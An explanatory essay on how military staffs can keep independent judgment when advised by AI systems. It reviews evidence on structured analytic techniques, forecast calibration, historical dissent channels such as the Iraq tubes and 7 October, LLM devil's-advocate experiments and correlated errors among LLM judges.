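Suppose a commander must decide by tomorrow whether to reinforce the river. As before, reinforcing means losing 3 units but prevents a loss of 5 if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile on average when the chance of attack is above 60 percent.

At 08:00 the commander and the intelligence officer agree on the exact question and the deadline. The officer submits the question to the system, which saves its estimate without displaying it. The staff also has to hide anything that would reveal the estimate, such as a red border around the sector on the map. This is easy to overlook. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists could see the AI's verdict in the list of cases before opening one, and some used it to choose which software to open the case in.

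By 10:00 the commander has read the main source reports and takes ten minutes to write an entry in the log:

"I put the chance of a crossing within seven days at 40 percent, perhaps 25 to 55. The enemy cancels leave every year at this time, and I have seen no report of bridging equipment. Such a report would change my mind. For now I would hold the reserve at the road junction."

A view the commander forms before seeing the AI's answer is independent of the AI's conclusion. But if the same software chose which reports reached the commander, its omissions affect both the commander's estimate and the AI's. The intelligence officer should therefore include some reports that the software ranked low.

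At 10:15 the commander opens the system's estimate, which is 75 percent. On average, reinforcing loses 1 unit at 40 percent and gains 0.75 at 75 percent, so the two estimates support opposite decisions and the wrong choice would be much worse than the right one. This triggers a review. Estimates of 55 and 65 percent would also fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but the wrong choice would be only 0.25 units worse on average, which may not justify two hours of staff time. Estimates of 65 and 90 percent would both favor reinforcing, so the commander could do so at once and let the staff investigate the gap afterwards.

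In the review, two officers list the evidence behind each estimate. They find that the system used an overnight satellite image of bridging vehicles that the commander hadn't seen, and that it wrongly treated the cancelled leave as unusual. When they correct this error, the system's estimate falls to 68 percent. The commander checks the image, makes a new estimate of 65 percent and orders the reinforcement.

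The log should also record why the estimate changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed mammograms before seeing an AI's opinion and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The staff can check a reason like "I saw the bridging vehicles", but they should give "the system seemed sure" only as much weight as the system's record on similar questions justifies.

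If the estimates agree, the staff should still check whether both depend on the same source. A long run of agreement is a poor reason to stop recording first judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the experimenters first showed the 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to build their trust in the system. The radiologists' accuracy then fell sharply when they saw wrong suggestions.

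### When there is no time

The review is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent more loss than the delay causes. In the example, a wrong choice would lose between 0.75 and 1 unit. If a two-hour review has a one in three chance of preventing it, the review is worth about 0.3 units. Suppose the delay lowers the chance that the reinforcements arrive in time from 95 to 85 percent. At a 70 percent chance of attack, the expected loss from the delay is 0.7 × 5 × 0.10, or 0.35 units, so the commander should decide without the review. The commander can often reduce this loss by telling the brigade to prepare to move during the review.

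A commander who has only a few minutes can skip the review and still write down a number before opening the AI's estimate. If a missile will hit in 40 seconds, there isn't time even for that. The commander has to do the independent thinking in advance, by deciding when the crew should follow the system and when they should not follow it, for example because the target is on a civilian air route.

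## Do structured analytic techniques reduce bias?

When a commander and an AI system disagree about the chance of an attack, the staff has to work out which evidence supports which view. Intelligence agencies have step-by-step procedures for this, known as structured analytic techniques, which are meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. In some, analysts simply list their assumptions, while in others, such as devil's advocacy and red teams, people argue against a judgment. In one of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, analysts rate every piece of evidence against every possible explanation. Several experiments have tested it, and on the whole it has not made people more accurate.

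### Adoption before testing

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the technique mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Analysts could choose whether to use such methods until after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which official reviews blamed partly on poor analysis. The US Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then made structured techniques mandatory, as Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, explains. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

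Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but there was very little testing behind this claim. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) knew of only one earlier experiment on its effectiveness, by Robert Folker of the US Air Force. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that Folker had found a significant advantage over less formal approaches. But according to Cheikes and colleagues, the result was mixed, because the method helped analysts solve only one of the two problems.

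More than a decade later, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, still found little systematic evaluation of the techniques. Their pilot study, based on interviews and a qualitative assessment, was encouraging, but the agencies did not fund a continuation. Many officials seem to have assumed that the techniques could do no harm.

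### The eight steps

An analyst at the river, where an enemy brigade may be about to cross, would use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses like this:

1. List hypotheses that cover every possibility without overlapping, such as an attack, an exercise and a bluff to draw the reserve forward.
2. List the significant evidence, including the absence of things one would expect to see, such as bridging equipment.
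3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and rate how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero counts as the most likely.
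6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine it.

Going row by row is supposed to stop analysts from building a case for their favourite hypothesis. The fifth step borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but hardly any single fact could refute "the enemy will attack this week", so the analyst has to weigh evidence on both sides.

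### What the scoring rule throws away

An example from the research literature shows what can go wrong when analysts count only the negative ratings:

| Evidence | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

The second hypothesis wins, although four of the five items fit the first one better.

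Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses all the evidence. It asks how much likelier each item is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratings don't contain that information, so suppose that each of the first four items is three times likelier under the first hypothesis, and the fifth is three times likelier under the second. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely and the items are independent, the odds are

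3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 27 to 1

in favour of the first hypothesis, or about 96 percent.

The rule reflects a sound idea, that one strong fact can outweigh several weak ones. If the fifth item were 100 times likelier under the second hypothesis, the odds would be 81 to 100, slightly against the first. But the matrix can't record whether an item is 3 times or 100 times likelier under one hypothesis than the other. It also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. If the second had started out nine times as likely as the first, the odds of 27 to 1 would shrink to 3 to 1.

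The fourth step can also discard useful evidence. In the earlier river example, fuel convoys appeared before 80 percent of attacks and 40 percent of exercises. An analyst could reasonably call them consistent with both and delete the row, even though seeing convoys doubles the odds of an attack. Three independent facts of that kind would multiply the odds by eight, and the analyst could delete all three.

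Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions, because the instructions don't define the boundary between "inconsistent" (−1) and "highly inconsistent" (−2). Suppose that five facts count mildly against an attack, at −1 each, and three count more strongly against an exercise. An analyst who readily gives −2 scores the exercise at −6 and the attack at −5, and concludes that an attack is likelier. An analyst who reserves −2 for extreme cases scores the exercise at −3 and concludes that an exercise is likelier.

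### Evidence in the technique's favour

Cheikes and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research corporation what had caused a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Half of the employees had experience in intelligence analysis. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among three possible causes, which were a loading error, static electricity and sabotage by a crew member. A journal published the study in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

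The study measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who favoured an explanation in one round rated the next round's evidence as more supportive of it. Among people without experience in analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without the technique and 0.19 with it, a large improvement but from only 12 people. The experienced analysts had less bias to begin with. Their correlation was 0.18 without the technique and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

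The technique also made errors of interpretation more balanced. When people without the matrix misread evidence that had no bearing on an explanation, they mostly took it as support, while those with the matrix took it as support and as contradiction about equally often. But the researchers found no sign that the technique reduced anchoring on the explanation that had looked best after the first round, though they considered this evidence weak because participants varied a great deal. The study therefore gives a headquarters little reason to expect the technique to protect a commander from anchoring on an AI system's first answer.

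Coulthart's 2017 review was more positive, concluding that the technique was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". The studies available at the time seem too weak to support that conclusion. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that one study had nine groups of three students, all of whom used the technique, so there was no comparison group. Another tested 27 junior engineers without analytic experience, and compared the technique with two methods that were not mainly for testing hypotheses.

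### Fifty British analysts and a captured man

Dhami and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience in the role. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day course in the technique and then had to use it. The others could work as they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the tribes' shares of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent), 12 of the man's characteristics, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are assumed to be independent, Bayes' theorem gives the tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

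| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error of the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. With so few participants, the results are compatible with anything from a 2-point reduction in average error to an 11-point increase. They are weak evidence that the technique does harm, but they do not support the confidence with which agencies adopted it.

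The technique did help analysts recognise which facts were informative. Their ratings of the facts' usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. Fifteen of them also checked whether their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one analyst in the other group. But none of this made their probabilities more accurate. They seem to have learned which evidence mattered but not how to combine it.

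Most of them also didn't follow the instructions. Only five relied on the negative ratings alone, while 19 counted evidence for and against, as most of the untrained analysts did. Nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. A commander shown one of those matrices would have seen reasoning that didn't produce the accompanying conclusion.

The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it. The task also favoured the other group in one respect, because the population shares mattered and the technique doesn't use them. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible but not certain, since a matrix might be more useful when analysts have hundreds of reports to track.

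### Tests with messier evidence

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence more like real intelligence. Its 227 participants, all Canadian graduates, judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check with a finding of "likely" or "highly likely" for one answer, and two informants rated with NATO's reliability codes. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, in which the same evidence pointed to opposite answers. Someone who gave a 70 percent chance of a gang member in one case should therefore have given a 70 percent chance of a street artist in the other.

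People who used the technique missed this standard by 22 points on average, and the others by 18. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from a method meant to make reasoning more consistent. The technique also didn't bring people's judgments closer to what Bayes' theorem implied from their own reading of the evidence. Some participants considered an informant's claim no better than a coin toss, which should have left the scores unchanged, but such claims still had about a third as much effect on the matrix as claims that participants considered certain.

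These cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. The participants were members of the public with a few minutes of instruction. But Karvetski and Mandel describe related work in which users of the technique counted two perfectly correlated facts as independent. An AI system can easily create this situation by summarising the same intercept in two reports.

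In a 2016 experiment, Martha Whitesmith tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in the form the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, using a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The technique did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The second result matters here because an AI system determines what a commander reads first.

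An experiment with 191 law students also found no benefit. Students with and without training in the technique mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias to correct. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

A later review of six experiments concluded that the technique has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. One of the review's two authors had helped run several of those experiments. Working separately, Whitesmith and the researchers who studied law students found no significant benefit, and Lehner's group found less confirmation bias only among people without experience in analysis.

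### Is the matrix the wrong way round?

Researchers have also tested the layout by itself. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. Some saw the usual matrix, with a column for each hypothesis, some saw a matrix with a row for each hypothesis, and some saw a paragraph about each hypothesis. The researchers designed one problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one answer, and people who considered contrary evidence would choose the other.

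Most people with the usual matrix or the text chose the answer that suggested they had counted only supporting evidence. Most people with a row for each hypothesis chose the other answer. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence for and against one hypothesis before moving to the next. The researchers had not preregistered the study, and results from a single problem are weak grounds for redesigning software. But swapping a table's rows and columns takes little effort, so a headquarters could test both layouts on its own staff.

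The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone and 15 percent on contrary evidence alone. The technique may therefore address a bias that most analysts don't have, at least on simple problems where they have no prior belief to defend.

### What did make estimates more accurate

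Statistical corrections to the British analysts' answers worked better than the technique. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, because the man belonged to exactly one tribe. When they judged only whether he came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to nearly 100. Splitting the possibilities into four tribes made each one look too likely, so the total was too high. A commander who reads separate estimates for an attack, an exercise and a bluff should check that they add up to 100 percent.

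The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100 percent. For example, estimates of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent total 120, so each loses 5 points, giving 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each estimate by the total instead reduced it to 13. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9, and averaging those of just three analysts achieved much of the gain.

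These improvements look less impressive next to two simple alternatives. Giving every tribe a 25 percent chance would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, about the same as a typical analyst's after the correction. Ignoring all 12 facts and repeating the population shares would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of the corrected average of 50 analysts. But the population shares would have put the wrong tribe first, whereas averaging more analysts steadily improved the ranking. An intelligence estimate should therefore state the base rate first, so that the commander can see what the evidence has added.

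Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, so the staff should collect officers' estimates before they see an AI summary or talk to one another.

Training can help too, if it teaches people to combine evidence. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the one they had rated more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning that used diagrams showing counts of cases instead of percentages, 83 percent did.

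### Correcting cautious forecasters

Forecasts from real intelligence work are stronger evidence than experiments with invented tribes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011. According to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the reports came from two teams at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa. Barnes had worked at the secretariat, but subject experts judged whether the forecasts came true.

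The forecasts were very good. About 94 percent fell on the correct side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. These figures exclude about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, whose outcomes experts could not clearly judge, and other forecasts worded too vaguely to convert into numbers. The average would still have been below 0.10 if both kinds had been included and scored cautiously.

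The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The problem was worse on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because analysts feared the consequences of a confident mistake. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, again found that analysts were well calibrated but underconfident, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used verbal probabilities.

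Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts with a formula that pushes them away from 50 percent:

new probability = f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original probability and a controls the strength of the correction. The value of a that worked best was 2.2, which raises the odds to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 92 percent (about 11 to 1), a forecast of 60 percent becomes 71 percent, and 50 percent stays the same. With this correction, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

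The researchers chose 2.2 to fit these same forecasts, so the improvement on new ones would probably be smaller. The correction would also make an overconfident forecaster's estimates worse. The AI system in the earlier calibration example gave 90 percent probabilities to events that happened 70 percent of the time, and this formula would have raised those probabilities to 99 percent. Each team and system therefore needs a correction based on its own record.

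A simplified version that used only the points on the Canadian unit's own scale did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. But it turned every 10 percent forecast into zero, including one that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The correction improved accuracy on average, but a commander who reads "zero" may stop watching the border. It would be safer to set a minimum probability above zero for events that would do great harm.

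### When software fills in the matrix

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI makes it practical to test competing hypotheses at scale, which used to take a lot of labour. Software could fill in the matrix faster, and it could apply one scoring rule throughout, which only one of the 25 trained British analysts did. But if the scoring rule stayed the same, the matrix would still favour the wrong hypothesis in the five-item example.

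Recent research on such tools has mostly examined questions other than whether they reduce bias. *Before the Action* (2026) benchmarks how well language models discover hypotheses, and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is one of the techniques it gives them. Discovery is worth studying because no scoring rule can select an explanation that nobody has listed. But a model that proposes good hypotheses may still rank them badly.

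In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model and a person work on the same map of an argument. The software extracts claims and evidence from documents and links each one to its source. It also records the assumption that connects a piece of evidence to a claim, and the conditions under which the claim would fail. The model can mark evidence as for or against a claim, and the user can override that marking. The model's proposed changes to the argument take effect only when the user accepts them.

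Four professionals from consulting, product development, law and immunology tried the system, and the researchers also worked through an intelligence scenario. These tests show that people can inspect and revise arguments in this form, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether people reach better conclusions.

Supporters of structured techniques make two main arguments. The first is that the techniques slow people down, which is why the director of Australia's National Intelligence Academy, writing for the APS Academy, recommends them. That benefit may disappear if software does the rating, because the analyst no longer has to slow down. The second is transparency. Gustafson writes in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that explicit assumptions and documented alternatives let a commander judge how robust an estimate is. An automated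 matrix could preserve that transparency, but only if the ratings determine the conclusion and someone can check them.

A matrix for the USS Iowa problem, with 60 pieces of evidence and three hypotheses, has 180 cells. If the software gets 5 percent of them wrong, there are nine errors, and an officer who spends two minutes checking each cell needs six hours to look for them. Most staffs would check only a few cells. The Cipher Brief article warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, and 180 coloured cells could easily do that. In the case of the Chinese ship, a matrix would have given the chatbot's false claim about the cargo its own row, with ratings as neat as those for genuine intercepts.

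An automated matrix that gives only ratings and a winning hypothesis would therefore provide mostly the appearance of rigor. It could inform a commander if it indexed the evidence and left the scoring to a better method. For each important fact, the software could estimate how often that fact would appear under each hypothesis, cite the basis for the estimate, and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program. Reports that share a source would be counted as one.

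Testers can check such a system with Karvetski and Mandel's mirror-image cases, swapping the evidence for an attack with the evidence for an exercise to see whether the probabilities swap too. They could also shuffle the order of the reports, which should not change the system's output.

The staff can then show the commander how much depends on a doubtful estimate. In the river example, even odds fell to a 40 percent chance of attack because convoys were twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise, while missing bridging equipment was three times as likely before an exercise. If convoys might be anywhere from 1.2 to 4 times as likely before an attack, the chance of attack is between 29 and 57 percent. Reinforcing the river is worthwhile only above 60 percent, so the commander can hold the reserve back without a more precise estimate for the convoys. The estimate for the bridging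 equipment matters more. If its absence were only 1.2 times as likely before an exercise, the chance of attack would rise to about 63 percent, which is above the threshold, so the commander should ask where that estimate came from before deciding.

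## Does built-in dissent change decisions?

A dissent channel is set up to carry disagreement to the decision-maker, for example from an officer who thinks the staff's estimate is wrong. Governments have tried several kinds. In two of the best-documented cases, the dissenters were right and their objections reached senior officials, who did not change course. Experiments have found more benefit from dissent, but there is still little evidence that AI critics help.

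| Arrangement | Who objects | How the objection reaches the commander | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | An agency or officer who disagrees with a joint estimate | A box, footnote or annex in the estimate | Readers stop at the summary |
| Devil's advocate | Someone with orders to argue against the prevailing view | A separate memo or a turn to speak in meetings | Listeners discount it as a role |
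| Red team | A group that plays the adversary or attacks the plan | The result of a wargame, or a report before approval | Organisers change the rules or set the result aside |
| Rival team | A second group with the same evidence | A competing estimate | Whoever picks the team also picks its conclusion |

### The aluminium tubes

In 2002 Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US intelligence agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The Energy Department, which has its own nuclear experts, also thought the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment.

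INR and the Energy Department both disputed the evidence from the tubes. INR also rejected the whole case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, while the Energy Department largely accepted it on other grounds, The New York Times reported. A reader told only about the dispute over the tubes would not have known that just one department rejected the conclusion.

The agencies issued their joint estimate, about 90 pages long, on 1 October. INR's view of the tubes appeared in a box at the end of the key judgements, the summary at the front. In an annex, INR also called the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", according to Dawn's *W. House admits using UK claim* (2003). A White House official later played down that comment as a standard footnote "59 pages away from the bulk" of the estimate.

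Few members of Congress read that far before voting to authorise the war ten days later. According to the aides who guarded the classified copies, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read past the five-page summary. In a survey reported in The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the full estimate, and the offices of 38 said their senators had not. The true number of readers was probably lower than 22, since senators would have been embarrassed to admit voting for a war without reading the evidence.

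The public saw even less of the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret estimate with the published version and found that phrases such as "most analysts believe" had replaced the dissents by INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. Readers could tell from these phrases which side had more supporters, but not which side knew more about centrifuges.

Poor placement can't explain why the dissent about the tubes had so little effect, though it may explain why the uranium dissent did. Waas (2006) reported in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* that President George W. Bush received a one-page summary in early October that included both departments' views. According to the passage Mother Jones quoted, the departments believed the tubes "more likely are intended for conventional weapons". Three months later, Bush told Congress in the State of the Union address that Iraq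 was buying such tubes to build a nuclear weapon.

Bush was given the page but may not have read it. He could also have had good reason to side with most of his agencies. But the speech presented the matter as settled and didn't tell the public about the dispute described in the president's summary. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

### Four warnings before 7 October

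Israel's military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since the 1970s, when a commission investigating the 1973 surprise attack recommended one. The unit, called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), had shrunk to a handful of staff by 2023, according to The Cipher Brief.

Most that September believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. The unit's head challenged this view four times in one week, according to a letter summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. He made this argument in written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, at an annual intelligence conference on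 the 26th, and in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

The officer wrote the letter in December, after the attack, so he may have remembered his warning as stronger than it was. The dated notes are better evidence that he gave one.

The Cipher Brief article attributes the failure mainly to the leaders, who treated Hamas's caution as beyond question and refused to see signs of change as warnings. Israel's military investigations similarly found that nobody at any level had seriously considered a mass invasion, The Jerusalem Post reports. The military learned only during the war that Hamas had come close to invading three times in 2022 and 2023, so the unit couldn't have used those episodes as evidence.

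The content of the warning may have made it easier to set aside. "Confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets, which Israel had been through many times. In the officer's summary, the argument rested on regional politics and did not mention preparations near the border. A general could have agreed with all of it and left the border forces where they were.

But a more specific warning failed too. A sergeant in Israel's signals intelligence unit, called "V" in a paper from the US research institute IDA, emailed senior officers shortly before the attack to say that Hamas's invasion plan was no longer just theoretical. A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." V had not been assigned to dissent, and the warning roughly described the coming attack.

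These cases are famous because disaster followed. When dissent persuades a commander to cancel a bad operation, there is usually no disaster and often no inquiry. The record therefore shows that correct dissent can fail, but not how often.

### Challengers with problems of their own

Challengers can be biased too. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write its own estimate of Soviet strategic forces using the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The organisers chose members who already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the actual number. A commander who commissions a rival estimate should therefore ask how its authors were chosen.

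A red team's usefulness depends on the people who run the exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, a red team under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper sank much of the American fleet in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the red team could do next. They had other things to test, but a red team can't reveal much about a plan's weaknesses if it may win only in approved ways.

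### Sincere and role-played dissent

Whether a dissenter had a choice affects how much a commander can learn from the objection. Suppose one in five of a staff's estimates is seriously wrong. A devil's advocate who has to object to every estimate will object to the sound ones too, so the objection alone leaves the chance of a serious mistake at 20 percent, and the commander can learn only from the reasons given. Now suppose an officer who is free to stay silent objects to 40 percent of the wrong estimates and 10 percent of the sound ones. Because this officer is four times as likely to object when the estimate is wrong, an objection means the chance of a serious mistake is 50 percent, and the commander has cause to worry even before hearing the reasons.

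In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups that included someone playing devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. The experiment measured ideas, so it doesn't show that sincere dissent makes a group more likely to be right about a fact. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites this and other research to argue that role-played dissent lacks authenticity and can threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group.

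Role-played dissent seems to be better than none. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence was less clear for the more elaborate method of arguing for a complete counter-plan. Most of this research took place in laboratories, where nobody's career depended on the plan being criticized.

After collecting private estimates, a headquarters can have the officer whose estimate is furthest from the rest speak first, since it can't order an officer to disagree sincerely.

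### AI as the critic

A language model is an obvious candidate for devil's advocate because it is always available and does not risk a career by objecting. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested one in this role with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained without data on Black defendants who had few prior offences. That system was right in only 37.5 percent of the test cases involving such defendants.

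The experiment tested four versions of a critic based on GPT-3.5, which challenged either the system's advice or the group's majority view, either only at the start or throughout the discussion. Only the critic that kept challenging the system's advice produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, of about 0.14 standard deviations. This result is fragile because, even if none of the four critics had any effect, there would be up to an 18 percent chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance.

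The improvement came mainly from cases like those in the system's training data. Critics are most needed when the system is wrong, but none of them significantly reduced how often groups followed its wrong advice. The critic that objected only at the start may have made people slightly more willing to follow correct advice. This could be chance, but weak objections might also make a recommendation look stronger, which would be dangerous if the recommendation were wrong.

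The critic had no information about how the researchers had trained the system. In one group it asked whether the system was biased against Black defendants, which was very close to the actual flaw, but it had no evidence to offer. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the critic information about the training data. In a headquarters, that would mean giving the critic the system's test record and the original reports.

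*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose between job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, as the sections of a military staff often do. In some groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. Its only information about the candidates came from what people wrote in the chat. The share of groups in which all three members chose the best candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent.

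The experiment doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the dissent, because the AI groups also received summaries and encouragement. Those groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement instead of better judgment. The groups also didn't start with an entrenched belief like the one in Israel, because each member's initial information pointed to a different candidate.

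Rank makes dissent harder. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. Final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. That figure combines discussions with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI's objections changed any decisions. The seniors also outnumbered the junior, so they would often have prevailed even without a difference in rank.

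The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the discussion. In another version, juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which posted them as its own. This was supposed to protect them, but they rated how safe they felt to speak at 3.17 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.25 without AI. Some juniors had watched the group ignore their argument. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A headquarters that passes a captain's doubts through a chatbot may protect the captain's identity but make the warning easier to ignore. Another officer willing to put their name to the objection would probably be a better messenger.

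### Nine models, two votes

Several models used as critics are less independent than they seem. Copies of one model share its training, so they are little more independent than repeated runs of it. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of text, and their makers refine them in similar ways.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

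A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average error correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Human judges also share errors, but they were worth four to six votes by the same measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were also worth only about two votes.

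When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. A commander who reads "all nine models agree" could easily think the answer is nearly certain when it has a roughly one in ten chance of being wrong.

The strongest models may be the worst choice for checking one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but pairs were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. If each model is wrong 8 percent of the time, then when one errs, another company's model has about a 60 percent chance (7.7 × 8 percent) of making the same mistake. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, since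 accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

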